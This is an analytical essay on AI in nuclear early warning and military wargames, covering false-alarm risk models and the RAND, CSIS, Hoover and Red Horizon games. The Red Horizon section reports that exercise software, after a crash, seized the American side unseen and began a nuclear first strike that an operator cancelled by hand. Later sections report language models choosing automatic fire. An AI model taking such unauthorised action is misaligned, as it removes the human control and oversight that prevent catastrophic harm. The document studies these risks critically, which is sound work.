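Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* acknowledges that methods developed for nuclear power stations and spaceflight are hard to apply to deterrence. Spencer Graves, whose prototype uses only the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, defends making estimates anyway. He argues that refusing to speculate has the same practical effect as assuming the risk is negligible.

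### What launch on warning adds

Supporters of launching before impact argue that a surprise attack could otherwise destroy a country's missiles and the means to command them, and that an enemy has less reason to attack if it knows the missiles will be launched before its warheads land. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* counters that the United States would retaliate against a real attack whether or not it fired early, so a policy of firing early makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely only when the warning is false. Alan Phillips, in *No Launch on Warning*, proposes waiting the few extra minutes until a warhead explodes, which would eliminate the risk of starting a war because of a false warning, though some missiles might not survive to be fired.

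How bad the trade is depends on how many unresolved alarms are real. Suppose that a crisis carries a 1% chance of a real attack, and that a real attack always produces an alarm that stays unresolved. In the illustrative crisis with a six-minute deadline, the expected number of unresolved false alarms is about 0.01, so an unresolved alarm would be real about half the time. With a three-minute deadline, the expected number rises to 0.2, and only about 5% of unresolved alarms would be real. This is the base-rate problem again, but here more false alarms stay unresolved because people have less time to dismiss them.

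With shorter deadlines, more false alarms therefore reach the leaders, and each alarm that reaches them is weaker evidence of an attack. Leaders who follow a fixed rule to fire on any unresolved alarm would ignore the second effect.

### AI in the warning system

The models of Marsh, Wallace and Barrett describe warning systems in which people interpret the data. The United States plans to connect its nuclear command and control to a wider military network that relies on AI to analyse incoming information, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same formula can be used to work out how AI might affect the risk.

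AI might help by reducing the number of alarms and the time needed to clear them. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites several analysts who think AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in early warning. In the illustrative crisis with a three-minute deadline, halving the number of alarms would reduce the risk from 18.5% to 9.7%. Halving the clearing time instead would reduce it to 1%.

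That second gain disappears if the deadline shrinks too, so faster analysis lowers the risk only if governments keep the time it saves for checking alarms. If staff clear alarms in 30 seconds on average but leaders have only 90 seconds to decide, the risk is 18.5% again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to develop AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis.

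AI may also save time on the alarms that contribute least to the risk. Barrett and colleagues assumed an exponential distribution without testing it against data, and a few unusual alarms may be much harder to clear than the rest. Suppose that 95% of alarms take one minute to clear on average and the other 5% take ten. With a six-minute deadline, the risk in the illustrative crisis is then 11.5% instead of 1%. If AI halved the clearing time of the easy alarms but not that of the hard ones, the risk would fall only to 10.7%. A program trained on past alarms would probably be best at the familiar ones, which people already clear quickly.

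Errors shared between warning systems could do more damage than separate ones. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose at NORAD, not in the sensors, and the sensor sites reported seeing no missiles. If an AI system combined satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, one mistake in the program could make both sources appear to agree. Staff could still catch the mistake if they had access to each sensor's original data and time to check it. Attackers might also try to corrupt the program, and two countries that used similar software could make similar mistakes.

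The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms have historically been more common early in a warning system's life. An AI system that its developers update often might never leave that early period.

The last quantity is the chance that leaders launch while an alarm is unresolved. An automated response protocol would make it 100%. If leaders launch half the time, as Barrett and colleagues assume for a crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch in the three-minute example is 9.7%, and automation would raise it to 18.5%. If leaders launch in only one of every 100 unresolved alarms, the chance is 0.2%, and automation would make a mistaken launch about 90 times as likely.

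## Crisis games between militaries that use AI: RAND and CSIS

Wargames let researchers watch people make decisions in a crisis, whereas analysts who model false warnings have to guess how leaders would react. Two American think tanks, RAND and CSIS, have run games between powers whose militaries rely on AI, and their conclusions seem to conflict. RAND reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the 2023 games described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, experienced players saw about the same nuclear risk whether or not they knew what their rival's AI could do.

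### A blockade that made no sense to the other side

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the RAND game, which is set in a future East Asia that China dominates. The United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against China, and every side has autonomous systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, has listed the game's moves in order.

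In the game, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The attack had little effect because China had done little to modernise its carriers.

Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, while China only watched. The two allies set the missile defences on their warships to work fully autonomously. According to RAND, players changed such settings during the game to show resolve.

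Next, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. This bewildered the American side, and the blockade failed. China hardened its position and began unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. Its forces sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies decided China's behaviour had become unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus, causing some damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

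Before the game, Wong's team wondered whether machines might destroy one another without anyone caring. Wong recalled that the game changed once it involved human deaths.

### Did machine speed cause the escalation?

Wong also said that "the machines escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage." The sequence of moves supports only part of that claim:

| Step | What machines did | What people did |
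|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on the carrier | Nothing apparent | The American side chose to attack |
| Exercise off the Senkakus | Missile defences stood ready but had nothing to shoot at | Japan and the United States chose the autonomous setting |
| One-ship blockade | China's AI directed it | The Chinese side went along with it |
| Sinking of the cargo ship | AI and drones helped to keep ships in port | China chose unrestricted submarine warfare |
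| Loss of the unmanned aircraft | The aircraft flew autonomously | China chose to resist the submarine hunt |
| Sinking of the submarine | Nothing apparent | Japan and the United States decided to attack |
| Missile attack on the fleets | Missile defences engaged the incoming missiles | China retaliated for the submarine |

The final attack is the first point in this sequence where speed clearly mattered, because weapons acted before anyone could step in. The fleets had seconds or minutes to stop the incoming missiles, and China had already decided to fire them. The first deaths resulted from a deliberate choice by Japan and the United States, which had kept more of their decisions in human hands than China had.

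The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary may omit a rapid exchange within one of the steps. Even so, people at a table cannot play at machine speed. A player or referee has to decide whether two autonomous systems traded shots within seconds, which makes the speed that person's assumption.

The moves better support another of RAND's explanations, that machines reach decisions in ways people do not understand. A single destroyer outside a single port might have been deliberately mild pressure, but the Americans could not tell, and China turned to harsher methods after the blockade failed. The Foundation also blames people's readiness to attack something with nobody aboard. China may have thought that sinking an empty ship carried little risk, but the sinking brought in the forces that sank the submarine.

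Burgess Laird, one of Wong's co-authors, gives a wider set of reasons for concern in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Laird argues that a state might strike first if it feared a sudden attack by fast machines, that fighting could move too fast for diplomacy, and that weapons programmed to exploit every opening might treat an opponent's restraint as a chance to advance. The game did not directly support any of these arguments. Nobody in it struck first out of fear of being too slow, and people misread a limited move that a machine had chosen, which is the reverse of the misreading Laird describes.

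No machine in the RAND game misidentified a target either. The cargo ship, the aircraft and the submarine were what the attackers took them to be. The game is therefore a study of inadvertent escalation. It covers the counter-escalation link in the five-link chain but not misidentification, unlike the Stanford game in which an AI weapon fires on Chinese boats.

The players came closest to an accidental war off the Senkakus. The missile defences were on automatic, so a false alarm could have caused them to fire on a Chinese aircraft without an operator's approval. The designers could have scripted such an accidental shot and watched how the Chinese players responded to the pilot's death.

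### Who decides and who is exposed

Wong and colleagues drew a more general lesson by asking, for each side, whether people or machines make the decisions and whether people or machines are in harm's way.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the scheme, escalation is less likely, and a miscalculation does less harm, when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, because people have time to intervene and a government has less reason to avenge a drone than a crew. Escalation becomes extremely likely when machines decide and people are in danger. In the game, Japan and the United States mostly followed the safer pattern, while China followed the dangerous one, taking directions from its AI and sending people to sea in submarines.

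The scheme explains the end of the game well, because China launched its heaviest attack after losing a crew. It explains the middle less well, because Japan and the United States had lost only machines when they decided to kill people.

Taking crews off ships and aircraft seems to make an attack more tempting, which raises the chance that someone uses force, but also to make retaliation less urgent, which lowers the chance of counter-escalation. If the first chance doubles and the second halves, the risk of war stays the same. A single game cannot show which effect is larger.

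Japan and the United States kept people in charge and put machines on the front line, but this restraint also left China to decide when the conflict would escalate. A government that wanted to avoid that position might automate more of its own decisions. RAND adds that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than unmanned ones, which also gives governments a reason to keep people exposed to attack.

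### What one game can establish

RAND called the study exploratory and recommended wargaming more scenarios. To show that AI caused the escalation, researchers would have to play the same scenario with slower, crewed forces and repeat both versions many times. Without that comparison, the particular players or scenario could equally have caused the outcome.

The small number of games also limits how well anyone can estimate the likelihood of escalation. If we start by assuming that every rate of escalation is equally plausible, a single game that escalates gives a 95% interval of about 16% to 99% for the true rate.

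Wargames themselves may lean towards violence. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that games give players a strong bias towards action, one that real leaders do not share. In a few games they ran with language models as players, both sides found ways out of the crisis until the designers gave one side the objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. The Chinese side in the RAND game started from a similar position, announcing that it would impose its will.

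The game is still useful. Wong cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that even intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them, and says games are good for finding those things. A baffling blockade ordered by a machine is a plausible example. Later researchers could use it to test questions such as whether players respond differently to the same odd move when they believe a person chose it.

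### A rival that always escalates

The CSIS researchers wanted something closer to an experiment. They said that claims about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody had tested those claims.

Two tabletop games involved 29 players in total, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. Because the countries were invented, players were less likely to act on their views of China or the United States.

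The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups whose briefings differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew Purple's capabilities, which roughly matched Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how good it was or how Purple used it to make decisions.

Purple was not played by anyone. The designers had scripted all its moves, without telling the players, so that it escalated in every round:

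- **Round 1:** A crisis develops between Purple and Orange. Each player picks three responses from a menu of 24, which has six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options in order of severity.
- **Round 2:** Purple fires cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base. Twenty get through, killing as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. Players choose a military response and the part of Purple's military network that it should affect: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or the weapons themselves.
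- **Round 3:** Purple attacks Orange's leaders and bases across Orange and Green, and hits Green's satellites and early-warning radars. It threatens to use nuclear weapons if Green strikes again. Players choose again.

CSIS calls this a 1.5-sided game. Every player faces the same provocations, so researchers can compare the responses, but nothing Green does can end the crisis. The escalation from a dispute to large-scale war was fixed in advance and is not a finding about AI, so the results concern only how Green's players responded to it.

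### What knowledge of the rival's AI changed

The comparison between the groups came out as follows:

| What the researchers compared | Round | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses | 1 | Not significant |
| Average severity of the responses | 1 | Not significant |
| Part of Purple's network to attack | 2 and 3 | Not significant |
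| Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | 2 and 3 | Not significant |
| Conventional military response | 3 | Significant: limited strikes when Purple's AI was known, a more aggressive response when it was unknown |

CSIS presents a change in targeting as one of its two main findings, although its own test found no significant difference in targeting. The evidence comes mainly from what the players said. Players who knew Purple's capabilities talked about attacking its decision-making systems to slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. They were wary of hitting the data centres that process Purple's information, because these often share a site with power and telecommunications, and civilian deaths could widen the war. Players who did not know Purple's capabilities preferred to destroy its weapons. They could not judge what an attack on its decision-making would achieve, and thought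 a visible strike on a few military targets would show resolve without much risk of escalation.

With so few players, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. If 20% of one group had chosen to attack Purple's decision-making systems, a standard test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 70% of the other group had done the same. The players also discussed the crisis with one another, so one persuasive player could have swayed several choices.

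The one significant result needs similar caution because the researchers made about six comparisons. Even if knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect on anything, six independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one significant difference about 26% of the time.

In the first round, players who knew what Purple's AI could do chose the mildest level of response 10 times, against 4 times in the other group, apparently because they trusted Purple's systems to notice a faint signal. Players who did not know chose responses of medium severity more often (60% against 36%), partly to probe what Purple could do. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the second at any given level about once in 25 games, and there were six levels at which it could have appeared.

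### Why the risk ratings and the choices may differ

If the third-round result is real, players who knew less about Purple's AI attacked more forcefully but did not think nuclear war was more likely.

Players rated the risk of the response they had chosen. Those facing an unknown AI argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning that a heavy conventional blow would stop the crisis from growing and make up for what they did not know. A player who believes this will rate a heavy blow as no riskier than a cautious player rates a limited strike. Equal ratings are therefore evidence about the players' confidence, but they do not show that the two responses were equally safe. Purple's behavior could not show this either, because Purple was scripted to escalate whichever response the players chose.

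The rating scale may also have hidden a difference. It ran from 1, no risk, to 6, a large-scale nuclear attack on civilians. Level 2 was a limited conventional confrontation, and level 3 was a conventional attack on Green's nuclear forces. A player who expected a large conventional war that spared those forces had no level that matched.

Both groups also read the same alarming briefings. By the third round Purple had already hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened nuclear use, which probably affected the ratings far more than a line about AI. Laird describes how such strikes could lead to nuclear escalation. In his hypothetical Baltic war, NATO uses swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, and Moscow interprets the attack as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces.

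Some of CSIS's claims about the study go further than its results support. Its researchers say the results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in how much they knew about that AI. Testing the broader view would take a third group whose rival had no AI, which the researchers propose for future work. In the game, the AI also existed only as a line in an intelligence report, so it could not misidentify a target or fire without orders.

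### Could Purple's machines have misread Green?

Most players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but some feared that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake this for preparation for an attack. The players accepted the risk because they thought they needed the information, and they hoped to explain their actions directly to Purple's leaders.

CSIS argues that the error is unlikely because wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, so a program trained on past data would predict another routine flight. This base-rate argument is sound if the program's estimates reflect how often wars happen. But engineers often train classifiers on extra examples of rare events so that the program does not learn to ignore them, and a military afraid of missing an attack might do the same. An automated response protocol with a fixed trigger would respond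 without any estimate of how likely an attack was.

Some players saw that if Green cut Purple's communications, it could make matters worse, because Purple's programs would have to work from old information. The plan to slow the crisis by striking Purple's decision-making systems has the same problem. It works if people take over when those systems fail. But if Purple has an automated system that launches when it loses contact with its commanders, as CSIS warns in a reference to the Soviet "dead hand", the strike could set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent. NORAD's readiness to treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack carries a similar danger, though there people were interpreting the loss.

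### Red Horizon: a launch that no player ordered

In Red Horizon, a negotiation training exercise at Harvard University, a program took control of one side from its players. About seventy participants play leaders of the United States, China, Russia and NATO, according to the Davis Center, the Harvard institute that runs it. The first edition took place on 1 December 2018. In the scenario, as described in Russia Matters' *Red Horizon*, the North Korean government has collapsed, Chinese troops have moved in, and generals in command of nuclear weapons are rumoured to be defecting.

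The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes an exercise in which the American team's monitoring system crashed during a quiet spell. The crash caused the exercise's AI software, whose goal was to win, to take over the American side without the players' knowledge. The software began a nuclear first strike on Russia and China. When an analyst restarted the central computer, the screen showed the planned paths of the American missiles and a countdown that started at 50 seconds.

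The players asked whether the Russians and Chinese could see it, and how to signal that it was an error. The staff member who operated the team's computer systems then cancelled the launches by hand, one weapon system at a time, with about five seconds to spare.

The incident is weak evidence about real command systems, since no military would connect its missiles to the software of a training game, but it is an example of a person on the loop. The operator needed about 45 seconds to stop a launch he had not expected, so he would have been too late if the countdown had lasted 40 seconds. He could act only because somebody had restarted the computer in time to see what it was doing.

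The Chinese, Russian and NATO teams learned of the launch only at the debriefing, so nobody found out how they would have reacted. In a real crisis, submarines surfacing to fire might well have alerted the other side before anyone could explain. Red Horizon had no control cell, the group of referees who throw out unrealistic moves in many wargames and who could have dismissed the launch as a software fault. If the operator had been a few seconds slower, the other teams would have had to respond to a nuclear attack that no American player had ordered.

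## The Stanford game in which an AI weapon fires on Chinese boats

In a game from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, an American warship's AI defence system picks the wrong target and opens fire on Chinese militia boats during a standoff near Taiwan. No machine picked the wrong target in the RAND or CSIS games. The archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024), dates the game from August 2023 to November 2024. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) analyses the choices of 214 national security experts who played the game in 48 teams, a large sample for a wargame.

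The Stanford game probably comes closer than any other wargame to testing a misidentification in a crisis. But its designers scripted the accident, so the game measures how people react to it, not how likely it is.

### A carrier group surrounded by militia boats

The game is set in 2026. In April, China sends an unusually large group of bombers into the zone where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. In May, the United States announces that it will supply Taiwan with advanced missiles and artillery, and in June Chinese forces rehearse what looks like an invasion of the island. The United States moves an aircraft carrier and its escorts close to the Taiwan Strait.

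Chinese coast guard ships order the group to leave. Fishing boats from the maritime militia, whose crews also work for the Chinese military, steer dangerously close to the American ships, and Chinese fighter jets lock their missile systems onto the ships. When a destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, militiamen fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing it extra security staff. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not fire back. But the American crews are overworked, and defences that rely on people cannot respond fast enough to so many possible threats.

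The commander asks to switch on a new AI system that connects the defences of all the ships in the group. It distinguishes friend from foe, ranks targets, and can either fire by itself or wait for a person's decision. The group is 25% to 30% more effective when the system fires by itself, because it shoots faster. The system has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis.

Only the president can authorise the AI system to fire. Each team plays the deputy cabinet officials and senior officers who advise the president, and has three priorities, in order of importance: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. Much of the scenario favours using the AI system, because the crews are exhausted, the machine is faster, and avoiding escalation ranks last. A team that keeps people in charge of firing does so despite these conditions.

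The researchers randomly varied three features, which gave eight versions of the game:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI assessed threats correctly in tests | 70–85% | 95–99% |
| Training | Basic tests in simulation; the whole crew has taken a computer course, but only some have practised on the system | Extensive tests, some under stress close to that of the crisis; a well-trained crew |
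| China's posture after the accident | Seeks escalation | Seeks calm |

The training feature combines how well the crew knows the system with how thoroughly engineers have tested it. If it had made a difference, nobody could have told which of the two was responsible.

### What the teams could recommend

In the first of two moves, each team describes the outcome it wants and picks as many of seven orders as it likes. The table also gives the label that the researchers later attached to each order:

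| Order | Label |
|---|---|
| Fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any weapon the commander thinks appropriate | Aggressive |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | De-escalatory |
| Hold fire without the president's approval | De-escalatory |
| Automatic fire: the AI chooses the target and fires | Aggressive |
| Manual fire: the AI chooses the target and a person fires | Aggressive |
| Full human control: a person chooses the target and fires | Aggressive |
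| Hold fire at all costs | De-escalatory |

Some orders on the list concern when the ships may shoot, and others concern whether a person or the machine controls the weapons. A team can sensibly combine the two, for example by holding fire unless fired upon and leaving every shot to a person.

### An accident that happens to every team

In the second move, the teams learn that after three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the AI system has fired on militia boats close to the group and killed Chinese fishermen. The dead become heroes in China, where people on social media call for punishing the United States. America's allies stay silent and wait to see what the United States will do.

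In the story, the president has put the weapon on automatic fire regardless of what the teams recommended, even if a team advised holding fire at all costs.

Of the five links in the chain, the designers scripted the contact, the misidentification and the use of force. They also scripted China's response, so the game provides no evidence of how likely the victims' government is to escalate. The players make two choices that affect the chain. In move one, they decide whether to let a machine fire without approval, which affects the use of force. In move two, they decide how the country responsible for the accident behaves afterwards, which affects whether anyone stops the exchange.

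The accident is plausible if the weapon is on automatic fire. Suppose it assesses 300 harmless contacts over the three days and is as accurate in the strait as in tests. At 95% to 99% accuracy, it would misjudge 3 to 15 of them, and at 70% to 85%, 45 to 90. Even at 99%, there is a 95% chance of at least one mistake if the errors are independent.

It is less clear that the accident is a misidentification. The teams learn that the system did not perform as intended, but not why. The militia had already shot at an American helicopter, so the program could have classed the boats as hostile by following its instructions exactly, and the fault would then be in the instructions. A technical fault is also possible. Real officials would want to know which had happened before deciding what to tell China and whether to switch off the same system on the other ships.

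The menu for the second move has no option for switching the weapon off, apologising or paying compensation. A team could put these steps in its written plan or treat them as "diplomacy", but an apology and a protest would then look the same in the researchers' counts of ticked boxes.

### What changed the teams' choices

Neither the AI's stated accuracy nor the training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. China's posture did.

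The result for accuracy is surprising because the least accurate version would make up to 30 times as many mistakes as the most accurate one. One possible explanation is that the game had too few teams to detect an effect. If the 48 teams split evenly, 24 saw each accuracy figure. With groups that small, the researchers would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams choosing an order, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

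The conference version of the study, which Lamparth and colleagues published in October 2024, covered only 107 players in 21 teams. Accuracy seemed to have some effect on human teams in that sample, but the effect was not statistically significant. The larger sample did not confirm it, as would be expected if it had arisen by chance.

The players may also have been unwilling to hand over firing decisions at any of the accuracy levels in the game. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, discussed the early findings in a Hoover Institution interview when about 300 people had played. She said that people generally did not trust the AI and hedged. They wanted some human control even if it reduced effectiveness, but nobody wanted a person working without any help from machines. If most teams preferred a middle setting in both versions, the accuracy figure could not have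 changed their choices much.

The script also contains no attack on the American ships, so no team that hedged by choosing the slower manual setting lost a ship or a sailor as a result. A version of the Stanford game in which some teams came under attack would be a better test of whether players still distrust the machine when doing so could lead to losses.

Finally, a single accuracy figure is hard to use without a base rate, and it does not separate false alarms from missed attacks. An expert who understood this might reasonably give the figure little weight.

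Schneider has since warned of the opposite danger. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, she argues that overconfidence in military AI could lead states to attack first or fail to anticipate malfunctions. Among other evidence, she cites an earlier wargame in which players overestimated a cyberweapon that might disable an enemy's nuclear command system, which made them more likely to strike nuclear arsenals first. Those players were on the brink of nuclear war with no good options, and the weapon seemed to offer a way out, whereas the Stanford players always had a cautious setting available. The two findings are compatible if people distrust a new weapon until they are desperate.

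### What the result on China's posture means

The teams received different news depending on which version of China's response they faced. In the escalating version, intelligence sources report a secret speech in which Xi Jinping, China's leader, says the time is right to take Taiwan. China declares the seas around Taiwan its internal waters and moves to control the island's airspace. In the calm version, China condemns the shooting and announces military exercises, but it calls for calm, and its militia and coast guard boats withdraw.

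The difference between the teams' responses matters for the argument over accidental war. The escalating version fits the sceptics' view that a mishap is only a pretext, because Xi's speech is about a long-standing ambition and the deaths at sea merely give China an opportunity. In the calm version, China treats the deaths as an accident that both sides can survive. To test whether a machine's mistake can start a war nobody wanted, the game would need a version in which the Chinese government had no plan to take Taiwan but felt forced by public anger to retaliate.

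The wording of the calm version is also inconsistent. In the first item, Chinese vessels continue to operate close to the American ships, but in the last they have left, so a team that noticed could not know which was true.

The researchers did not include teams that faced no accident, so they cannot separate the effect of the shooting on teams' responses from the effect of China's later moves. They also did not include teams whose ship fired because a sailor made the mistake, so they cannot tell whether it mattered that a machine fired. League and Dawson complain that most wargames that claim to be experiments have too few such baselines. The Stanford game is better designed than most, with random assignment and many repetitions, but it lacks these two baselines.

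### Are aggressive teams consistently aggressive?

To see whether teams behaved consistently, Lamparth and colleagues labelled every option in both moves as aggressive or de-escalatory. They report that teams that were aggressive in move one had a 0.94 probability of being aggressive in move two (95% interval 0.86 to 1), against 0.65 (0.50 to 0.78) for teams that were restrained in move one. There are good reasons to doubt the apparent implication that an accident makes hawkish teams fight and gives cautious ones pause.

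Some of the labels are hard to defend. Full human control of the weapons is labeled aggressive, as is letting the AI choose its targets and fire. Elsewhere, Lamparth and colleagues list not using the AI weapon among the passive choices, which is closer to how most players would see it. In one sample game, a simulated team worried about accidental escalation chose to hold fire unless fired upon and to have a person make every firing decision. The first choice is labeled de-escalatory and the second aggressive.

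The options for the second move are more lopsided. Only two of the 14, diplomacy and economic incentives, count as de-escalatory. The 12 aggressive ones include invading, but also defending, gathering intelligence at home and abroad, and a military posture called "preserve status quo/deter". A team that chose three options at random would make more aggressive choices than de-escalatory ones 97% of the time, so a probability of 0.94 is about what random choices would produce.

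Lamparth and colleagues call the labels subjective and say they use them only to compare groups of players. That is reasonable for comparing people with language models, since both had the same options, but it does not help readers who want to know how often an accident leads to aggression.

The two probabilities also don't appear to match their description. In the 21-team version they were 0.905 and 0.667. The only fraction with a denominator of 21 or less that rounds to 0.905 is 19/21, so all 21 teams must have counted as aggressive in move one. The second probability has a margin of error of 0.190 either way, which is 4/21 and about right for 21 teams, so it is most likely 14/21. But then all 21 teams would also have counted as restrained, and the same group cannot have two different chances of being aggressive later.

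Both figures are most likely shares of all the teams. If so, 19 of the 21 teams made an aggressive choice in both moves, while 14 made a de-escalatory choice in move one and an aggressive one in move two. Many teams would be counted in both groups because they told the ships to hold fire and also chose who would control the weapons.

In the full sample, 0.94 and 0.65 would then be 45 and 31 of the 48 teams. If at least 45 teams made an aggressive choice in move two, at most three did not, so at least 91% (31 of 34) of the teams that made a de-escalatory choice in move one went on to make an aggressive one. The gap between 0.94 and 0.65 would arise mainly because fewer teams began with a de-escalatory order than with an aggressive one, so it would not show that early restraint leads to restraint after an accident.

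### Aggression and the risk of war

Even a good measure of aggression would not measure the risk of war, as another group's version of the scenario illustrates. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how staff at George Mason University adapted the Hoover scenario in December 2023 to compare human advisers with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. A human team and GPT-4 separately advised the American president for three turns, and staff played China against each.

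The human team was much more aggressive than GPT-4. It authorised lethal force if that was the only way to reach the stricken destroyer, ordered offensive cyber operations and had the navy escort merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 recommended purely defensive rules and extensive diplomacy. China backed down against the human team, but against GPT-4 it seized Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast, and prepared to invade Taiwan itself.

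This was one game on each side. Americans played China, and they had not been fully separated from the human team's discussions. The result is therefore weak evidence that threats keep the peace. But an aggressive response is not necessarily likely to cause a war, and the risk depends on the opponent. After an accidental shooting, a show of force might deter a government looking for a pretext but provoke one that believed the shooting was deliberate.

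### How early language models played the game

Much of *Human vs. Machine* concerns whether language models could stand in for the experts. Lamparth and colleagues gave the same briefing to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and later GPT-4o, and had each model write out a whole six-person team's discussion and then the team's decisions. Each model played 80 games, ten for every combination of accuracy, training and Chinese posture. All three models are now obsolete, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

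GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 options about as often as the human teams did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. The two models differed on some of the most dangerous options. Per 100 games, GPT-3.5 chose automatic fire about 19 more times than GPT-4, and firing on the Chinese boats about 23 more times. GPT-4 tended to let the AI pick targets and leave the firing to a person.

Giving the models the president's three priorities made GPT-3.5 choose to fire on Chinese vessels about 17 more times in every 100 games, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It also made GPT-4 less likely to choose two of the orders to hold fire. The models may have followed the ranking of the priorities, which put protecting American lives first. An official who gave a real system the same list might expect it to be more careful.

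The weapon's stated accuracy influenced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but had no detectable effect on people. In one sample discussion, GPT-4's simulated vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for automatic fire because the system was so accurate, but the simulated colleagues settled on manual fire. The difference between models and people may exist partly because the models played more games, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

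The simulated teams were poor imitations of human ones in other ways. Their members rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to argue before deciding. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. But longer discussions made the models more aggressive, and GPT-4o became more aggressive than the human teams. A researcher could therefore alter the apparent risk of war by changing how much the model wrote before deciding.

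### The same accident from China's side

Hoover later ran the game with the roles reversed. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, describes a session in Washington in autumn 2025 in which Keating took part. The players were China specialists and congressional and policy staff from both American parties. They acted as vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and advised Xi on whether to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of Chinese ships facing an American carrier.

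The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. In the American version of the game, that was the lowest accuracy in the range given for the more accurate weapon. Keating calls it "only" 95% and lists it among the reasons for caution, along with the system's lack of combat experience. His team chose to use the system but require a human order before it fired. All the other groups also kept a person in the loop, and none of them changed that decision as the crisis worsened.

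A few days later in the story, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing several people. American politicians demanded revenge, and American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy. Intelligence reports suggested that the president was close to formally allying with Taiwan and stationing troops there.

This accident is harder to interpret than the one in the American version, where the president had overruled the advisers and chosen automatic fire. Here the players had chosen a setting that should have prevented the weapon from firing without their approval. Either the malfunction bypassed the approval step or the designers ignored the players' choice to keep the story moving. In the first case, the game represents a real but narrower danger. A person in the loop can reject a misidentified target but cannot stop a weapon whose approval step has failed.

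Keating's account is a player's report of one session, without counts or a comparison group, and the players were again Americans guessing at Chinese decisions. It does suggest that people defending American ships are not the only ones who prefer human control. In October 2026, Keating argued in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the dangers of AI-enabled weapons remain even when a person makes the final decision.

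## Experiments on people checking a machine's identification

Most players of the Stanford game wanted a person to keep some control over the AI weapon. That control protects a fishing boat or an airliner only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. In the five-link chain, this human check comes between misidentification and the use of force, and psychologists have described two ways it fails.

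Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, for example by accepting a wrong identification without looking closely. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 are a common example. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is the better guide. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, by the paper's account, the crew overrode the computer's correct identification. Rejecting a machine's advice is not always a bias, since the Soviet officer who dismissed the satellite warning in 1983 was right.

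### What each bias does to the number of wrongful attacks

In the earlier example, the radar's classifier is right 95% of the time. Of 990 harmless contacts, it labels 49.5 as hostile on average and clears the other 940.5. Suppose an operator also looks at each contact, identifies 90% of them correctly, and then sees the machine's label. The operator acts on the shared answer if the two agree and has to choose if they disagree.

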